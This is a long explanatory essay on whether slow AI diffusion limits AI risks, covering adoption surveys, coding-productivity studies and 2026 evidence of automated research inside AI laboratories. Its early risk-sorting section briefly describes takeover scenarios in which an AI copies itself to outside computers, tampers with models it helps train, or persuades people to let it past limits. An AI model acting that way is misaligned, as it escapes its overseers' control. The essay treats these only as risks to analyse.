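The diffusion objection applies only to dangers that need wide adoption. The table sorts MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges by how much adoption each one needs. "None" means no use outside the company that built the system.

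| Challenge | Adoption it needs |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | None to begin with, possibly more to succeed |
| New destructive technologies | A few actors |
| A small group seizes power | A few actors |
| A government locks in its values | One actor decides, but the technology must reach a whole population |
| Digital minds suffer | None |

An AI system inside one company could copy itself to outside computers or tamper with the models it helps to train. But taking over a country would be much harder if hardly any factories, banks or armies relied on AI. Slow diffusion therefore gives some protection against takeover, which supports the critics' objection.

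One group with a capable model might design a dangerous virus, although it would still need a laboratory and materials to produce it. Drone swarms require factories, but a single government can order them before the rest of its economy adopts AI.

Slow diffusion makes the risk of concentrated power worse. If everyone had equally good AI, no group would gain much advantage from it. The longer a few people have much better systems than everyone else, the more time they have to use that advantage. A coup that relied on an obedient robot army would require thorough adoption of AI in the military, but not in the rest of society.

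A dictator who wanted to lock in a set of values permanently would probably need surveillance and enforcement throughout the country. Citizens wouldn't have to choose the technology, so ordinary adoption rates are weak evidence of how fast it would spread. The state would still have to install and run it, which takes time.

**Digital minds.** Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer. If one could, it could suffer before it was widely used, because a company might run millions of copies on its own computers. Legal questions about how employers or customers should treat such systems would become more pressing as more people used them.

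So none of these five challenges requires hospitals and law firms to change first. Other items on the list, such as sharing great wealth, depend on wide adoption. This sorting doesn't show how likely any of the dangers is, since a virus that only one group needs to build may still be too difficult for every group that wants one.

### Limits that better design cannot remove

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the AI Futures Project point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that Alexander's reply mostly talked past them because it treated recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement. They do not consider it central, because building and deploying powerful AI faces bottlenecks outside the systems themselves, which better design can't remove. On diffusion, the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that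 recursive self-improvement, if it ever arrived, would be no exception to the usual patterns.

The answer covers two kinds of bottleneck. A hospital's licensing rules slow the *deployment* of an AI system, but they don't apply to an AI company's own research, so this half of the answer doesn't affect the decoupling argument.

The bottleneck to *building* a system is more relevant. If a laboratory needs data from real-world use, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, slow diffusion would also hold back capability. Whether it needs that data depends on whether training on games, code and internal work carries over to everything else, a question Cotra raised.

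The AI Futures Project also disputes how firm the outside limits are, since an AI much better than people at persuasion might convince people to let it past some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can become much better than trained people at persuasion or forecasting. The AI Futures Project replies that earlier observers would have set the limit on forecasting skill too low. In 1980 the best forecasters seemed to be professional pundits, but later research identified ordinary people who did better, and methods for combining forecasts then improved on their results. There is also no reason to expect that evolution on the savanna produced the best possible forecasters.

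Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misreads them, because they tie human ability to tools rather than biology. The correction is fair, but an official with an ordinary chatbot might still be no match for a company with a much better one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump. Its researchers compare their forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous everywhere but too steep to ski down. Evidence that automation is gradual therefore doesn't favour either side, though evidence about the rate at which it speeds up research would.

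Narayanan and Kapoor think the field is nowhere near recursive self-improvement (RSI), and they report finding more unsolved research problems in its way than they had realised. But in the footnote that the joint Asterisk article repeats, they admit that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. The concession is modest, and they don't specify how much more likely, but it means that, by their own account, evidence from inside AI laboratories bears on their forecast.

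### The first harmful use and the last adopter

Cotra put the difference between the two sides most clearly in April 2025, when she told Narayanan in their published conversation that they were asking different questions. He was asking when AI will have changed every sector, which depends on the most conservative adopters in medicine or law. She was asking where the first explosive consequences will appear. She was especially worried about illegal and harmful uses, because regulation and customers' preferences do not hold them back the way they do useful ones.

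She feared companies would put nearly all their effort into AI research and release only enough products to keep investors interested. They might not bother to build a good personal assistant, for example, because it would be much easier to build after explosive progress. The outside world would then see little change for several years, then a great deal at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He also thought companies had already put far more work into products than they had hoped to.

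Cotra then tested this with a hypothetical experiment showing that AI could guide randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather control other steps, such as access to the materials, and hoped that regular testing would give warning long before AI reached that point. But he could accept some version of a pause in AI development if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. He therefore allowed that a capability might call for drastic action before the economy had adopted it, though only with much better evidence than anyone had at the time.

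Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see how AI companies used their own systems, and that they found AI working at the level of a team leader, handling purchases and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan called this "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. Both wanted rules that would make such information available, and Cotra noted that outsiders were not getting much of it at the time.

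## 2023 to 2026: measurements of how fast AI has spread

Outsiders know little about how AI companies use their own systems, but since 2023 economists and statistical offices have collected a lot of data on how everyone else uses AI. The two camps still disagree about whether AI has spread quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this debate "surreal" because each side seems to become more certain as more evidence comes out.

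The measurements differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose an accounting firm gives a chatbot to all 100 of its accountants. Sixty use it at least occasionally, and thirty use it every week. The chatbot assists with 5 per cent of the firm's working hours and saves 2 per cent. The accountants spend the saved time on longer reports, for which clients pay the same fees. Adoption is then 100 per cent if measured by access, 60 per cent by any use and 30 per cent by weekly use, but profit has fallen slightly because the firm pays for the chatbot.

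### Deployment is not diffusion

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite a chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users about two months after its release, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". They also consider the chart's comparisons poor, since a social network is of little use until your friends join, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. Curious people tried ChatGPT quickly, but growing from 100 million users to 200 million apparently took another year.

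Their most striking example concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The number probably comes from Sam Altman, whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August 2025 as saying that daily use had just risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. So the 1 per cent describes only free users, but they were the great majority. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* puts paying subscribers at about 5 per cent of users in April 2025.

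This supports the critics, since most people ignored a large gain in capability for most of a year. But the barrier was also easy to remove. Use jumped within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and nobody had to retrain staff or change a law. (Whether all those users needed the extra thinking is another matter.)

By July 2025, about 10 per cent of the world's adults were using ChatGPT and sending 2.6 billion messages a day, according to a study described in the Harvard Gazette (2025). That is four or five messages per user per day. Altman usually reports weekly users, and Evans, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, gives Altman's latest figure as a billion. Evans would prefer a count of daily users, because he doubts that a tool does much for someone who opens it once a week. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT users spent about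 17 minutes a day in the app, only 6 per cent more than eight months earlier.

### What American workers report

The best long-running evidence on AI use at work comes from a survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they questioned about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. They recruited people online and weighted the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey.

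"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI", a 2024 paper based on a survey of Americans, reports that 39.4 per cent of adults used generative AI. Among workers, 28 per cent used it for their job, and 10.6 per cent did so every day. From how often and how long people used it, the paper estimates that AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all American work hours. People who think adoption is fast can cite the share of adults using AI, and people who think it is slow can cite the share of work hours.

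The economists have continued the survey every quarter. They later changed the order of the questions and revised the 2024 results, as the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) notes, so it is a mistake to compare the original 39.4 per cent with recent figures. The revised series starts at 44.6 per cent. The table combines their data on overall adoption, adoption for work and time savings with two series from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

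| Measure | Start of the series (2024 or early 2025) | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that AI saves | 1.4% | 2.2% |

People who used AI in the past week report saving the equivalent of a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. But this figure depends on their own estimates of how long the same work would have taken without AI, and those estimates can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is better evidence about how well people judge their own speed than about what AI can do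 now.

Other surveys find far more occasional users than regular ones. Gallup questioned 23,717 employees in February 2026, and Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that half of them used AI at work but only 13 per cent did so daily.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, in more than 80 per cent of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40 per cent of occupations, and for less than 3 per cent of job tasks.

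Workers in very similar jobs therefore differ a lot in whether they use AI. A model that can help one paralegal can probably help another who does similar work, so differences in what AI can do are unlikely to explain why only one of them uses it. This is good evidence for step 2 of the diffusion objection, that wide use lags behind capability.

### Personal computers and the internet

In the original paper, Bick and colleagues compared generative AI with the internet and the personal computer. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.5 per cent of adults used generative AI. The internet had reached 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent after IBM launched its PC in 1981. At work, though, AI and the PC spread at about the same pace.

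The Decoder objects that PCs and the internet cost more and needed more infrastructure. People had to buy a computer before they could use one, but most people who try ChatGPT already own everything they need. This makes the comparison unfair as a test of how eagerly people adopt technologies, but it doesn't show that AI spreads slowly, since low cost is one reason a technology might spread fast.

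Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant access probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it makes diffusion feel much faster than it is. People once had years to get used to a technology before they could afford it. Now people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it, and they usually decide not to.

The result also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Hobbyists owned computers before 1981, universities used the internet long before 1995, and developers could build on OpenAI's GPT-3 two years before ChatGPT. Starting from GPT-3 would add more than two years to AI's adoption time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog also objects that speed should be measured by the share of the population using a technology, not the number of users. This objection applies to the chart of 100 million users but not to Bick and colleagues,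 who compare shares.

None of these comparisons covers how people reorganise work around a technology, which is what delayed the payoff from electric motors.

### Counting firms

Estimates from surveys of firms vary much more widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, and about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work. Yet 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to a TechInformed article on the note.

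These results can all be true at once. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 910. If only the large firm adopts AI and 400 of its employees use it, then 10 per cent of firms have adopted AI, 40 per cent of workers use it, and 91 per cent of workers work for a firm that has adopted it. The surveys also differ in their wording and in how much a firm must use AI to count as an adopter. Senior managers, who answered the third survey, may also overstate adoption because it sounds modern.

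The 18 per cent comes from the US Census Bureau, which has asked firms about AI since 2023. In late 2023, 3.7 per cent of firms reported using it. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which would include the advertisements, and the reported share rose sharply. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump that is partly due to the new question.

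Even before the change, the trend was unclear. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. But The Economist, in *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, weighted firms by their number of employees and estimated that adoption had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent, most sharply among large companies. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, by contrast, the share of workers who said they used AI for their job rose from 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 40.7 per cent in the fourth.

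The AI Futures Project argued that AI spreads quickly because employees can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer. The 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues only partly supports this. Of workers whose employer encouraged them to use AI, 83 per cent did so, compared with 7 per cent of other workers. About four fifths of those who used AI at work had an employer who encouraged it. Employers may mostly encourage AI where it is useful anyway, but these figures make it doubtful that employees can spread AI very far by themselves.

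### From saved hours to output

If AI saves 2.2 per cent of work hours, the economy doesn't necessarily produce 2.2 per cent more. Workers may take the time as leisure or spend it on something of little value. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of law, where competition may cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents in less time, each may file longer ones, without the court resolving any more cases.

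American productivity has grown faster since the third quarter of 2022, according to a Kansas City Fed study of AI's possible role. That was just before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots cannot have caused the start of the rise. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports a St. Louis Fed finding that industries where workers reported saving one percentage point more of their time with AI had productivity growth 2.7 percentage points further above its pre-pandemic trend.

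That effect is too large to come from saved time alone, because saving 1 per cent of hours should raise output per hour by only about 1 per cent. The industries probably differ in other ways too. The correlation was only 0.32, so differences in time savings account statistically for about a tenth of the variation in productivity growth. The St. Louis Fed's economists say the correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the growth.

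Individual firms report larger gains. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, a law firm estimates that AI saves each attorney two to three hours a week, and a professional services firm says AI helped it increase revenue by 35 per cent without adding staff. A hospital system in the same survey is adopting AI gradually and avoiding system-wide changes, as the critics would expect.

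### Software, where adoption went furthest

Software development is a good test of the diffusion objection because it has few of the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals. Programmers need no licence, they can usually test their work immediately, and many enjoy trying new tools. Coding agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision, came into common use only in the first half of 2025. By February 2026, developers were using them in an estimated 22 to 29 per cent of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), which covered 128,018 projects.

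In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

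Pull requests per active developer rose 109 per cent, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Part of the rise was common to all developers and may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically reliable, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

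Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and then kept rising. The code changes also became larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. AI helped much more in recent projects (44 per cent) than in those begun before 2022 (12 per cent, which might be due to chance). The factory owners David described likewise gained less from electric motors in old buildings.

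The company was close to ideal for this experiment because it sold AI products and let developers use as much AI as they liked. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound. Ten months is still far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take, but one company's code is only a small part of an economy.

The extra code also had to go through review. Pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. Developers didn't reverse changes more often than before, but this could mean either that the lighter review was good enough or that serious defects had not yet been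 found.

Some companies may prefer to accept slower reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many pull requests from AI agents receive no review.

**From code to finished products.** In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before most programmers had such tools. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

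| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects a developer worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at each stage because people still have to do part of the work. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier examples of the bottleneck model. In that simple model, at 0.25, making half of all tasks free would raise output by only 26 per cent if workers stayed in their old tasks. If the workers from those tasks all moved to the remaining ones, output could reach 2.5 times its original level. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether programmers who write less code can spend their time on review and planning.

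Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps during their first three months has not. The researchers can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or users need time to find the good ones.

The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, such as a small tool that saves one department an hour a week. Such tools don't appear in app stores, but they may be where code that is easy to produce helps most.

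Two other sources also find modest effects on output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) suggests that AI writes about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that developers now update new Python packages about 13 times in their first year, up from 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure was already 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

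**The critics' explanation.** In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI has compressed the work of writing software but left two other parts of the job largely unchanged: deciding what to build, and checking and taking responsibility for what is delivered. Writing code was always only part of the job, and studies put it at between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time.

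Demirer's results fit this account well. The company that He and colleagues studied fits it less well, because human checking there declined within months of the order to double output. Narayanan and Kapoor say that software teams can't safely ship important code without understanding it, and that law and professional norms can keep people responsible even if AI becomes reliable. Even if both claims are true, a company under pressure may not keep checking. If other companies also check less, the bottleneck will turn out to be partly a matter of choice, and AI could spread faster but less safely.

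### Employment

Layoffs are one possible sign that AI is replacing workers quickly, though Narayanan and Kapoor think companies often blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons. Since March 2025, companies announcing mass layoffs in New York have been able to tick a box to say that AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This is weak evidence because companies may prefer not to tick the box. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that AI tends to reduce hiring more than it increases firing, in which case layoff notices would miss most of its effect.

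Research by Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap lasted three and a half years, there would be about a tenth fewer jobs than without AI. The estimate may overstate the loss because it leaves out engineers who started working for themselves.

Over a longer period, the software profession has grown while part of its work has been automated. The economist Brad DeLong writes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose work is broader.

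Studies of other occupations seem to conflict. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. But the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

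In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs stayed stable or grew.

Both results could be right. The Danish surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before coding agents became common. A firm can also stop hiring beginners without reducing the pay or hours of its existing staff, so a study of people who already have jobs could miss the change.

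Remote work could also explain the American result. Most jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs, and many people now do them from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. Like AI, that would reduce hiring of young people in these jobs, and at about the same time.

One way to separate the effects of AI and remote work is to look at AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. This weakens the case that remote work is the cause, but it could still explain part of the gap.

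### What the data imply about future diffusion and capability

The surveys show that many people tried AI quickly and that it still assists with only a small part of their work, but they give much less information about how long it will take to spread to the rest. The share of work hours in which AI assists rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in less than two years. The data so far fit two projections. If the share keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all hours in 30 to 35 years, which fits the critics' forecast of decades. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in seven or eight years.

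It is even harder to infer how fast capability is growing. He and colleagues had detailed records of who used AI and when, but they couldn't work out how much of the gain came from better models, because developers were also using AI more during the months when new models came out. As a check, they tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones had. Demirer and colleagues did find that gains followed the timing of major releases, so better models may well have helped, but neither study reliably measures capability growth.

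Use lags behind capability, which makes this problem worse. Someone who judged AI by what most people did with it in early 2025 would have missed the thinking models almost completely.

The software studies are more relevant to an intelligence explosion in another way, because AI research also involves writing and checking code. If researchers at AI companies have to understand every result before building on it, a seventeenfold increase in code might speed up their research only slightly, as it did with software releases. The speed-up could be much larger if they can let AI do most of the checking, as the company in He's study began to do.

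## 2026: automated AI research inside the laboratories

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI now does, and METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. This evidence matters more to the dispute than any survey of office workers. If AI companies adopt their own systems quickly and this speeds up AI progress, an intelligence explosion does not require wider diffusion. If progress hardly speeds up despite quick adoption, there will be no explosion, and slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, will not be needed to explain why.

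### When the loop accelerates

The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology in general can also describe AI research:

growth rate of capability = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here *A* is how capable AI is at research. As before, λ sets how much progress speeds up when research effort *S* increases, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that AI supplies all the effort. An AI that is twice as capable then does twice as much research on the same chips, so *S* rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only when λ is greater than β. (The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β.)

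Take β = 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling capability multiplies the contribution of effort by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, but ideas become twice as hard to find. The growth rate is then about 0.81 times what it was. If λ is 1.2, the same sum gives about 1.15. The table shows the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value:

| | After 1 doubling | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
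| λ = 1.2 | 1.15 | 2 | 4 |
| λ = 1.2, with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, which is a strong assumption. But acceleration only requires λ to exceed β, so a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 would also produce it. With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the whole economy, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, each doubling would cut the growth rate to about a third. Anyone who expects this loop to explode therefore has to believe that ideas in AI research get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general.

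Scarce computing power makes acceleration harder, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run the AI that generates them. If research effort combines thinking and experiments with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the company's supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, doubling capability multiplies effort by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. A λ of 1.2 then works like a λ of 0.84, which is below 1, so the loop fades. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, effort approaches a ceiling however capable the AI becomes.

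Companies keep buying chips, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on each one. If every doubling of capability also doubled the number of experiments a chip could run, the bottleneck would disappear. That seems plausible for small tests, but less so for testing whether a method works in a company's largest models, which requires training a large model.

AI also doesn't supply all the research effort yet, which weakens the loop further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent better AI raises research effort by 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more effort eventually raises capability by 1.2 per cent, the product is 0.36. A first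 gain of 1 per cent then leads to another 0.36 per cent, then 0.13 per cent, and the total never passes about 1.6 per cent. If the product reaches 1, the gains stop shrinking and the acceleration sustains itself. In a rough calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops are currently too weak for this, though they appear to be strengthening.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

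In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

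In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how an eightfold increase in code might affect researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, a standard economic model with an elasticity of 1 makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive, which is the square root of 8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. These figures assume that AI helps only with code, so the true gain could be higher. It could also be lower, because an AI may write ten lines where a person would have written four.

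Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, which is sensible given how badly the programmers in METR's 2025 trial judged their own speed.

Code and surveys reveal little about whether Claude can do research, so Anthropic ran more specific tests:

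- **Speeding up a training program.** Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model so that it runs faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- **An open research problem.** Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.
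- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November.

In the first two tests, people chose the goal and decided how to score the result. The agents' solution to the supervision problem also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The 129 moments favor Claude in the comparison with humans, because Anthropic picked cases where the human had chosen badly. Claude's score would probably be lower across ordinary decisions, although its rise over five months is still evidence of improvement.

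Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems matter. It argues that progress could compound anyway, because most AI advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions and Claude did the rest, each researcher could steer far more work. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The software company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem.

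In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company did not find a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

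These figures show that AI companies have adopted AI very quickly, as the *AI 2027* team predicted. They are much weaker evidence that research as a whole has sped up, because a laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work to AI and still spend most of the year waiting for the same few training runs.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR later examined the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

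From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, internal surveys and documents about work that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their main findings, which METR published on 5 November:

- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.
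- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. Its researchers changed their minds about this several times and are not confident in it.

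METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", as quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers the 80% estimate uncertain. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

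METR's estimate and Anthropic's September finding could both be right, because Anthropic looked for a *sustained* doubling of the pace and METR's range includes speed-ups well below two. The estimates also rose with newer models. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

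The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these internal models, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Even a careful outsider with all the public data could therefore have missed an acceleration, as the decoupling argument predicts.

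**METR's result is compatible with a loop that fades and with one that explodes.** In the equation above, a one-off increase in research effort is enough to double the growth rate. Effort has to rise about 2.7-fold if λ is 0.7, and about 1.8-fold if λ is 1.2. What happens after that doubling depends on β. Only a longer series could distinguish the two outcomes, by showing whether the pace keeps rising without a matching rise in chips and staff.

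Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Todd's forecast uses a six-month rise, which Claude itself measured, to predict the automation of tasks that may well be the hardest to hand over.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

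How much less overall progress speeds up than people's work is disputed. In the spring, when staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift as it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean speeding up people's work about fortyfold. Its author is very sceptical of the estimate and expects a gain of that size to speed up progress much more than twofold.

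METR's study gives some support to Redwood. If 40-fold uplift doubles the rate of progress, and the relationship follows a power law, 12-fold uplift would multiply it by about 1.6. METR's guesses imply a somewhat larger speedup than that, even though the true uplift is probably well below 12-fold. But the uncertainty in all these numbers is larger than the difference between them.

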